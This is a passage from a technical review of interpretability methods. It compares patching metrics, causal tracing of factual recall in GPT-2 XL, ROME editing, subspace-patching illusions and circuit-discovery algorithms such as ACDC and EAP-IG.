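ACDC did much worse without KL divergence on two of the tasks. Conmy and colleagues write that dropping KL divergence improved its results on the docstring task, but their own figures show a slight decline. HISP did slightly better with the task's own metric every time, so the advantage of KL divergence depends on the algorithm. On the IOI task, this is probably because the two algorithms treat negative heads differently. When ACDC maximises the logit difference, it removes any edge if doing so raises that difference. HISP ranks components by the absolute size of their estimated effect, so a negative head can still rank highly.

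Even with KL divergence, ACDC had trouble finding the negative heads. Its main IOI circuit contained nine heads, all from the manual circuit and none negative. Conmy and colleagues recovered heads 10.7 and 11.10 only after lowering the threshold to 0.00398. The circuit then had 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not found, such as 9.2 and 11.11. With logit difference, ACDC missed the negative heads at every threshold.

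Hanna and colleagues made the same comparison for gradient-based methods. EAP can't use KL divergence because it takes the gradient on the clean run, where the unpatched model's output is compared with itself. The divergence is therefore at its minimum of zero, and its gradient is also zero. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because it takes gradients on blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, where the outputs differ from the clean output.

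On the IOI task, the circuits that EAP and EAP-IG found with logit difference levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8. Hanna and colleagues note that this gap did not appear with KL divergence. Their wording leaves it unclear whether KL divergence improved the estimates or made the patching circuits worse.

The clearest difference came from a task in which the model has to name a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". With KL divergence, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, but neither circuit based on actual patching was as faithful. Hanna and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG may have scored so well by leaving out important negative heads. This is possible because they used KL divergence only to find the circuit and tested it by probability difference, which increases when such heads are left out.

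Some researchers rank edges by the absolute size of their scores to try to keep negative heads, which work against the answer, while still using logit difference as the metric. Choosing the edges with the highest positive scores would give a better-performing circuit, but it would drop these heads.

### Using several metrics

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics for every patch, since running the model takes far more compute than calculating another metric from its output. Agreement among the metrics is stronger evidence than any one metric alone. When the metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most. How the metrics disagree can also help researchers work out what the patch did.

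| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Logit difference rises, but the log probability of the right answer does not | The patch suppresses the wrong answer or damages the model |
| Log probability rises, but logit difference does not | The component promotes both answers, for example by making names more likely |
| Logit difference falls, but probability hardly changes | The right answer was already close to zero |
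| Accuracy jumps after a small change in logit difference | The two answers were almost tied |
| KL divergence changes, but logit difference does not | The patch affects words outside the task |

Metrics can disagree about whether a finished circuit works, although Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice to matter less at that stage because all metrics should agree. One docstring circuit that Conmy and colleagues found had a higher logit difference than the full model (0.58 against 0.48), but its KL divergence from the model was still 0.33. In such a case, KL divergence is the better guide to whether the circuit reproduces the model, because logit difference only shows that the circuit can do the task.

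Agreement between metrics is also stronger evidence when they measure different things. On a single prompt, probability and log probability always move in the same direction, so their agreement adds almost nothing. *Weight Patching* (2026) made a more informative comparison, between KL divergence and an internal metric (the similarity of an intermediate activation to a reference vector), and found nearly the same heads and neurons with both. On the IOI task, researchers can similarly measure a name mover's attention to "Mary". This would show which earlier heads control the name mover, even if backup heads or a negative head hide their effect on the final answer.

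## Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, tested under different choices

GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to find where the model recalls such facts. They corrupted the subject's name with Gaussian noise, restored ten adjacent MLP layers at a time, and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer.

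Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring MLP outputs helped most at the last token of the subject's name, where the best window of layers, centred on layer 17, recovered about 6.6 percentage points. Restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject while processing the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

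They varied the corruption themselves. Extending the noise to the next token, or matching it to the real distribution of embeddings, gave much the same results, but every version still used noise. They also found exceptions to the pattern, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows".

### The peak under other corruptions and metrics

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, so each can serve as the corrupted version of the other. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%.

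The effect of restoring MLP layers at the last subject token peaked clearly near layer 16 with Gaussian corruption, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement, whichever metric was used. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with Gaussian corruption. The results differed in the same way in the smaller GPT-2 large.

Noise may distort the activations, as in the IOI task. It can also hide that the subject is a landmark in a city, whereas replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji preserves that information. Part of the higher peak under noise could therefore come from general information about the subject, which the model may well need to recall the city.

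Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the original result is illusory or overly inflated, and they point to addition and subtraction in GPT-J, where token replacement gave the sharper peak. Elsewhere in the paper, they are more suspicious of Gaussian corruption and write that it could conceivably produce illusory results.

The choice of metric also affects the other half of the original claim, that recall happens at the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five layers, summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token, and divided by the sum at the middle subject tokens.

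| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Measuring effects by probability exaggerates the strongest ones, which makes the last token look more important under both corruptions. With Gaussian corruption and logit difference, the middle tokens matter more. Token replacement thus weakens the evidence for particular layers but strengthens the evidence for the last token, so no single setting is the stricter test of both parts of the claim.

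### Restoring several layers at once

Meng and colleagues used windows because restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect. Zhang and Nanda also found a weak peak or none when they restored layers one at a time, with either type of corruption. They then compared restoring a whole window together with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Under the original settings, with Gaussian corruption and probability as the metric, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Under other settings, the peak was typically at least 20% higher.

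Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. If a researcher restores only layer 15, the MLPs in layers 16 to 19 still receive mostly corrupted input from the residual stream and add their own corrupted outputs to it. Restoring all five layers prevents this. The effect may also require several layers to be restored at once, just as an AND gate requires all its inputs to be on.

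Measuring in probability can also make the effect of restoring several layers together exceed the sum of their separate effects, even when the layers don't interact. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% and restoring each of five layers adds 1 to its logit. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 2.7%, a gain of 1.7 percentage points, and five such gains add up to about 8 points. Restoring all five layers together raises the probability to 60%. In logit difference, the joint gain and the sum of the separate gains are both 5.

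A window result therefore shows that the clean outputs of these layers together restore some of the answer, but not which layers are needed, or how many. A ten-layer window also covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, and the layer at which a researcher plots the effect is only the middle of the window. Meng and colleagues mostly kept their claims within this limit. They inferred from the weak single-layer effects that information accumulates over several layers, and their hypothesis is about a range of layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

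The most important layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts, traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third version. Rephrasing a prompt about the Space Needle changed the layer from 18 to 14. These examples are few, but they are a good reason not to assign a fact to one layer after tracing a single prompt.

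### Other and newer models

Meng and colleagues also found the early MLP site in other models of up to 20 billion parameters, though attention in the first layers played a larger part in some of them. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, used attribution patching on several language models and found early MLP and attention layers active across the tokens of the subject's name. In versions of these models extended to accept images, the early site was inactive for subjects shown in a picture.

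*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. As in earlier work, restoring early MLP layers had a larger effect than restoring early attention layers in the GPT and Llama models, but the reverse was true in the Qwen models, including one trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

A second test did not confirm the Qwen result. Choe and colleagues restored the clean state but kept the attention outputs at their corrupted values. This should have removed the effect if attention was responsible, but the effect hardly fell. They concluded that this test does not suppress attention enough, and instead zeroed the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers, which again pointed to attention. Their explanation may be right, but they changed the test after its result disagreed with the first. Their tracing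 also kept Gaussian noise and probability, so they did not test whether the contrast between model families holds under the change in method that weakened the peak in GPT-2 XL.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers needed to recall a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only chosen layers process the name, passing each chosen layer's output directly to the next. The skipped layers received activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process the name. The model still answered "German" when the embedding was passed directly to layer 4, but answered "English" when it was passed directly to layer 5.

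In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses. These results fit the weak effects of single layers in GPT-2 XL. However, the alternative sets show what the layers can do under intervention. In a normal run, for example, layer 8 never receives the output of layer 4 directly.

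### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues also tested their hypothesis by editing facts in the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model associates a subject with a new answer, such as the Space Needle with Paris. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and those at layer 18, close to the tracing peak, carried over best to rephrased prompts. This agreement is between averages over many facts, so it doesn't show that a fact traced to layer 10 is easier to edit at layer 10.

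Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact and each of several layers, they measured the tracing effect and the success of an edit at that layer:

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If tracing located the stored fact, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

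This test is less informative than it looks because ROME worked well at almost every layer. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

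Tracing was most useful for a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit must make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject's name. Even on that task, tracing added only about three points.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact. An edit succeeds if changing the weights alters the answer, and a change in one layer may override what many others contribute. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, and a mismatch between the two methods does not refute the tracing result.

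Later comparisons on other kinds of model are mixed:

- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing effects and editing success varied together across layers in one model, LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but much less in another, Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a wide range of layers.
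- *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better edits.
- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma3. Layers chosen by tracing scored 95.22 for reliability, the last three layers 94.77, and layers chosen separately for each input 96.00.

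The positive results for LLaDA and the audio models are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues because they come from comparing the average effects of layers or word positions, as in the original study. Tracing may help choose a good region to edit in a given model even if it doesn't help choose the layer for a particular fact.

### Patching a single direction

Why can an edit work in a layer that doesn't store the fact? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, traced one possible reason to a finer kind of patching. Instead of replacing a layer's whole activation, a researcher can replace only its component along one direction v, a vector of length 1:

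patched activation = original + (p′ − p) · v

Here p is the component along v in the original run, and p′ is the same component in the run that supplies the patch. Researchers often use gradient descent to find the direction v whose patch best changes the answer.

Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 times the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected, because the output ignores it. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but is always 0. Now take the direction that combines the first two equally, and patch from input 5 into input 1:

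1. The original activation is (1, 0, 1), and the one supplying the patch is (5, 0, 5).
2. Their components along the direction differ by 4/√2, entirely because of the first unit.
3. The patch adds this difference along the whole direction, so both of the first two units rise by 2. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the input.

The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs and the dormant unit turns that difference into an effect, though neither unit does this in a normal run.

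An MLP layer allows many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, it maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 to carry the position signal of the IOI task, although earlier work had found no significant role for that MLP. They trained another in the residual stream after the same layer. If the logit difference falls by more than 100%, the model on average gives the wrong name the higher logit.

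| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual stream direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction has a considerable effect, but patching the whole activation, which includes that direction, has almost none. Researchers could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

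The same happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues also showed that intervening on a single direction can often closely imitate a ROME edit. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit could therefore succeed by opening a dormant pathway, which would explain why ROME works in so many layers. Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation, that an edit succeeds by changing one of several steps needed to recall a fact, wherever the fact is stored.

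Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Real inputs vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too. They argue that the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal, fails the test of removing the disconnected part, because the patched output then drops from 5 to 1.8.

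The number depends on whether the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues don't rescale it. Rescaling it, as in the experiments they criticise, changes the activation to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, so the toy network can't be used to show that the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the network's labels artificial, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions.

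Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment on GPT-2 small and also changed about 4% of answers with the MLP direction and 70% with the residual stream direction. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything, and warn that the logit measure can mislead, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. The two sides disagree about how much the patch's effect matters, but both accept that this MLP does not normally carry the position signal.

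The reply's best objection on factual recall is that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues expect that it would fail on other facts. This weakens the claim that a useful direction for recall would show the same problem, but it also gives researchers another reason not to use a direction that works on one pair to locate a fact. Testing the direction on new facts would detect this overfitting, and patching the whole layer would show whether the effect depends on isolating that direction.

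## From importance scores to a circuit: estimators, averaging and pruning thresholds

A patching experiment measures the effect of one edge on the model's output for one prompt. To find a circuit, a researcher has to measure or estimate this effect for thousands of edges, combine the results from many prompts, and decide which edges to keep. Two researchers who use the same corrupted prompts, replacement value, patching direction and metric can still arrive at different circuits if they carry out these steps differently.

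### ACDC step by step

ACDC patches edges one at a time and decides whether to keep each one before moving to the next. Conmy and colleagues define it for a set of clean prompts, a corrupted counterpart for each, and a threshold τ. Let G be the full model and H the current circuit. To run H, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt but gives every edge outside H its activation from the corrupted prompt.

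1. Start with H equal to G, and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. Take the first node and list the edges that enter it.
3. Temporarily remove one of these edges, which gives a smaller circuit H′.
4. Compute the rise in average KL divergence, KL(G ‖ H′) − KL(G ‖ H).
5. If the rise is less than τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise, put the edge back.
6. Test the remaining edges into this node, then move on to the next node.

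Suppose τ is 0.05 and H currently has a divergence of 0.20. If removing an edge would raise the divergence to 0.23, ACDC removes it. If removing the next edge would raise the divergence from 0.23 to 0.30, ACDC keeps it. ACDC always removes an edge if doing so lowers the divergence.

Because removals are permanent, the result depends on the order in which ACDC visits components, as in the OR gate. By default, ACDC tests later layers first and, within a layer, goes from higher to lower head numbers. On the induction task, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by going from lower to higher numbers. The numbering of heads within a layer does not affect what the model computes, so this difference comes purely from the search.

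### What the threshold controls

The threshold limits the damage from each removal, not the total. The small rises add up, and the only guarantee is

KL(G ‖ final circuit) < τ × number of edges removed

With a threshold of 0.005, ACDC removed 1,119 of the docstring model's 1,377 edges, so the divergence could in principle have reached almost 5.6. It was actually 0.33, but a researcher learns this only by testing the finished circuit.

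| Metric used for pruning | Threshold | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | none | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| KL divergence | 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| KL divergence | 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Logit difference | 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The 34-edge circuit closely matches the 37-edge manual circuit, but on average both give a wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. The manual circuit's logit difference is −1.6. The threshold that best reproduces the earlier research therefore doesn't give a working circuit. Lowering it to 0.005 also adds head 1.2, which the manual study described as helpful but not essential.

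A threshold has the units of its metric, so a threshold of 0.05 on KL divergence is not equivalent to 0.05 on logit difference. Conmy and colleagues also tried a rule that drops an edge only if its removal changes the metric by less than τ in either direction. This rule should keep negative heads in the circuit, but on the IOI task it recovered the manual circuit less well than maximising the logit difference.

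Without a manual circuit for comparison, researchers need another way to set the threshold. For a task in which Pythia models copy a token from earlier in the prompt, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001. It discarded any threshold if another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence. It then required circuits to keep at least 80% of the model's accuracy with a divergence below 0.5, and a person picked one of the remaining thresholds for each model. The chosen circuits contained 2.6% to 32.9% of the edges, and the next lower and higher thresholds gave circuits that differed in size by a factor of two to three. This procedure is easy to repeat, but its limits are arbitrary too. The circuit for Pythia-1.4b had a divergence of 0.499, so a slightly stricter limit would have excluded it.

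The pruning condition printed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does not subtract the current circuit's divergence. This must be a mistake, because the paper reports a final divergence hundreds of times the threshold, which the printed condition would not allow.

ACDC is also slow because it runs the model again for every edge it tests. Conmy and colleagues needed eight minutes on one GPU to find their main IOI circuit, using 50 prompts and a coarse graph. Some larger circuits took several hours. In the copying study, finding a single Pythia-1b circuit took up to 3.5 hours.

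### Three estimates from gradients

Gradient methods avoid patching edges one by one. Méloux and colleagues calculate that exact patching takes two runs per edge for each prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts on GPT-2 small. For each prompt, EAP estimates the effects of all edges with two forward runs and one backward run.

The formulas for EAP, EAP-IG and conductance are easiest to compare if the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in n equal steps, by blending the two prompts' embeddings. Let aₖ be the activation on an edge after k steps, and gₖ the gradient there, meaning how fast the metric changes with the activation. Both are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

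EAP = (aₙ − a₀) · gₙ

EAP-IG = (aₙ − a₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁) / n

conductance = (a₁ − a₀) · g₀ + (a₂ − a₁) · g₁ + … + (aₙ − aₙ₋₁) · gₙ₋₁

Suppose someone buys petrol at several prices and wants to know the total cost. EAP multiplies the total litres by the last price. EAP-IG multiplies the total litres by the average of the posted prices. Conductance multiplies the litres bought at each price by that price and adds up the results. This is the only correct method if prices and amounts both vary.

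With a single step, EAP-IG would take its gradient at the corrupted prompt, so it does not reduce to EAP, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also notes. All three formulas give the effect of moving towards the clean activation. The effect of corrupting an edge has the opposite sign, but this does not matter when researchers rank edges by absolute value.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues introduce CEAP, which scores edges by conductance. They show its advantage over EAP-IG with a function that sums two branches as its input rises from 0 to 3.

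| Input | Change in branch 1 | Gradient for branch 1 | Change in branch 2 | Gradient for branch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch 1 changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, and branch 2 changes it by 1. EAP-IG multiplies branch 1's total change of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. For branch 2 it gets 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it ranks the branches in the wrong order. Branch 1 moves most while its movement has no effect, and EAP-IG ignores this. Conductance gives 2/3 and 1, the true contributions. (Wu and colleagues print the EAP-IG scores as 10/3 and 3. Both are three times too large, but their order is the same.)

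Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks branches correctly whenever their effects are additive. The residual stream is a sum of branch outputs, but later layers process it non-additively, so the proof does not cover a whole transformer. Wu and colleagues also point out that the scores are computed along the path that activations take in the intact model. Fixing the excluded edges at their corrupted values changes that path for the remaining activations.

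Wu and colleagues tested stability in four GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task, the years task and subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. For each task they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit with each set, and computed the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. The overlap was higher with CEAP than with EAP-IG or about the same, but CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL, they were more faithful for nearly all agreement templates, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive.

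A method that always returned the same edges would be perfectly stable but useless. Wu and colleagues ruled this out for CEAP by checking that its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Their results support conductance as a less noisy way to choose edges, but don't show that it finds circuits that work better.

### Edges that gradients miss

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, while patching can make a large one. Kramár and colleagues (2024) developed AtP*, another refinement of attribution patching, to deal with false negatives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* names two causes of these false negatives: attention saturation and cancellation between direct and indirect effects.

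Saturation occurs when a head attends almost entirely to one token. Suppose a head's attention is split between "Mary" and "John", and the score for "Mary" is higher by 8 before the softmax. "Mary" then gets 0.9997 of the attention. If a patch changes the difference to −8, that share falls to 0.0003. But the gradient at the starting point is only about 0.0003, so the linear estimate of the fall is 16 × 0.0003, or about 0.005. The edge that controls the head's attention therefore seems unimportant. EAP-IG should help because it averages gradients at points between the two prompts, and the attention has to shift somewhere between them.

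Cancellation occurs when a component affects the output in opposite ways along different routes. Suppose a component directly adds 1 to the logit difference and indirectly subtracts 0.6, for a true effect of 0.4. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1 instead of −0.6, the total estimate is zero, and a moderate error in one route makes the method miss the component completely. Self-repair creates such opposing effects, so the problem probably affects many heads.

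Rough estimates can be good enough to select edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in Syed and colleagues' docstring experiment, EAP's scores explained only about 27% of the variance in the effects measured by patching. EAP still recovered manual circuits better than ACDC, because selection depends on the order of the scores, not their exact size.

### How much scores vary between prompts

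Edge scores would vary from prompt to prompt even if researchers measured every effect exactly. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt of the IOI and years tasks. For many edges, the standard deviation across prompts was close to half the mean, so an edge that changes the logit difference by 0.2 on average would typically change it by between 0.1 and 0.3. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

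Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP adds substantial noise to the natural variation. This is true relative to the mean, but EAP's scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects. The ratio of standard deviation to mean rose because the mean shrank by a larger proportion.

An edge's score can vary widely between prompts even when its average is estimated precisely. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. Either is precise enough to tell a strong edge from a negligible one, but not to sort the many edges whose scores lie close to the threshold, where a tiny difference determines whether an edge is in the circuit. This is consistent with the bootstrap tests of Méloux and colleagues, in which redrawing the prompts changed the circuits.

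Circuit discovery can use fewer prompts than the configured number. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* set ACDC to use 256 prompts per circuit, but the software processed only one batch, so each circuit for the largest model was based on 64 prompts.

### Combining scores across prompts

Summing and averaging give the same ranking of edges, but the median can change it. If an edge has an effect of 1 on 40% of prompts and no effect on the rest, its mean is 0.4 and its median is 0. Using the median therefore drops edges that matter on only a minority of prompts.

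Taking the absolute value before or after averaging can also change an edge's score. Wu and colleagues average the signed scores and then rank edges by the absolute value of the average. HISP, as Conmy and colleagues adapt it, is almost the same estimate as attribution patching but takes the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. If an edge adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half, signed averaging gives it a score of 0, the lowest possible, while HISP gives it a score of 2.

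A plain average also gives more weight to prompts on which the model has a strong preference. Because gradients add up, averaging the scores is the same as scoring the metric's average over all prompts. A researcher could instead divide each prompt's scores by the size of the model's behaviour on that prompt, so that all prompts count equally. Wu and colleagues prefer the plain average, partly because dividing gives extreme values on prompts where the model has almost no preference.

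### Seven configurations on one model

Méloux and colleagues tested how much such settings matter in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They found a circuit with each of seven configurations and measured its overlap with the median circuit, which on each task was identical to at least one of the seven. Their estimators included two further variants, EAP-IG (activations), which blends internal activations instead of inputs, and clean–corrupted, which averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

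| Estimator | Combination | Replacement | Years: edges | Years: overlap | Years: error | IOI: edges | IOI: overlap | IOI: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted | 23 | 0.417 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.286 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | Sum | Corrupted | 17 | 0.098 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Median | Corrupted | 10 | 0.086 | 0.20 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Mean | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.72 |
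| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Mean by position | 33 | 0.298 | 0.41 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Corrupted | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| Clean–corrupted | Sum | Corrupted | 16 | 0.419 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.071 | 0.69 |

The lowest overlap on the years task, 0.086, corresponds to three shared edges out of 35. Méloux and colleagues attribute it to two changes from the median circuit's settings: using the median instead of the sum, and corrupted instead of mean activations. Judging from the table, the switch to the median seems mostly responsible. When only the activations were changed, all 16 edges of the resulting circuit were in the median circuit. When the sum was also replaced by the median, only three of 10 were.

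The Jaccard index also falls when circuits differ in size. That 16-edge circuit scores only 0.571 although every edge in it is also in the 28-edge one. In the same test on the base model, Llama-3.2-1B, one configuration gave a 448-edge IOI circuit that contained all seven edges of the median circuit, but the Jaccard index was 0.016.

Another reason the IOI results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct are weak evidence is that the circuits have only 3 to 12 edges, whereas Conmy and colleagues needed 1,041 to represent the manual IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. With circuits this small, an overlap of 0.071 means one shared edge out of 14. The circuits also disagree with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Their low overlap therefore shows that selection is unstable when it keeps so few edges, but it can't show that the model has several circuits for the task. High overlap is weak evidence here too,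 because the agreement circuits in the same test had overlaps of at least 0.53 but errors of 0.73 to 0.76.

The reported KL divergences, about 0.000009 for IOI circuits with an error of 0.69, add to the doubt. A divergence that small normally means that two output distributions are almost identical, which is hard to reconcile with different answers on most prompts.

GPT-2 small gives a fairer comparison, because its IOI circuits had errors of only 0.10 to 0.14. Of the four configurations that used EAP-IG with blended inputs, three gave identical circuits and the fourth gave one with an overlap of 0.783. EAP's circuit had an overlap of 0.391, and the circuit from EAP-IG with blended activations shared only one edge with the median. In this test the estimator mattered more than the averaging or the replacement value.

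Méloux and colleagues also varied all the settings at once to produce 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, but most of the 464 appeared in fewer than 30%. The circuits therefore all came from a small part of the model, but which of its edges they included depended on the settings.

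### Thresholds on graphs of learned features

Counting how often an edge survives can also be used to build a circuit. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this with attribution graphs, which describe how a model reaches its answer to a single prompt. Most of their nodes are learned features rather than heads or MLP layers. A separately trained network, the cross-layer transcoder, extracts these features from the model's activations. Each edge's weight estimates the direct effect of one feature on another.

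An unpruned attribution graph is too large to read, so analysts keep only the most influential nodes and edges. They set one threshold for nodes and another for edges. A node threshold of 0.6, for example, keeps enough of the top nodes to account for 60% of the total influence. Parekh prunes the same graph with many pairs of thresholds and gives each edge an inclusion frequency:

s(e) = configurations that keep edge e / all configurations

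An edge that survives in all nine configurations has a frequency of 1 and belongs to the core. An edge that survives in six has a frequency of 0.67, and Parekh calls it contingent. An edge that survives in three has a frequency of 0.33 and counts as noise. The consensus circuit consists of the core edges.

The method fails if the configurations are nested, so that each looser one keeps everything the stricter ones keep. The edges common to all of them are then the edges of the strictest, so the consensus adds nothing. Parekh confirmed this with three pairs of node and edge thresholds, (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99). The consensus matched a single configuration on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and all 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. *CIRCUS* once calls this configuration the loosest, but by its own argument it must be the strictest.

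Parekh avoids nesting by pairing a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges, or the reverse. For example, (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes but many of their edges, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps many nodes but few of their edges. Across nine such configurations, the consensus circuit matched the circuit from a single configuration on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and on none of the Llama prompts. The mean Jaccard index between configurations was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about half their edges.

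These differences come entirely from the thresholds, since the prompt, graph and edge weights were the same each time. They do not show how much two analysts would typically disagree, because Parekh chose the thresholds to produce different circuits.

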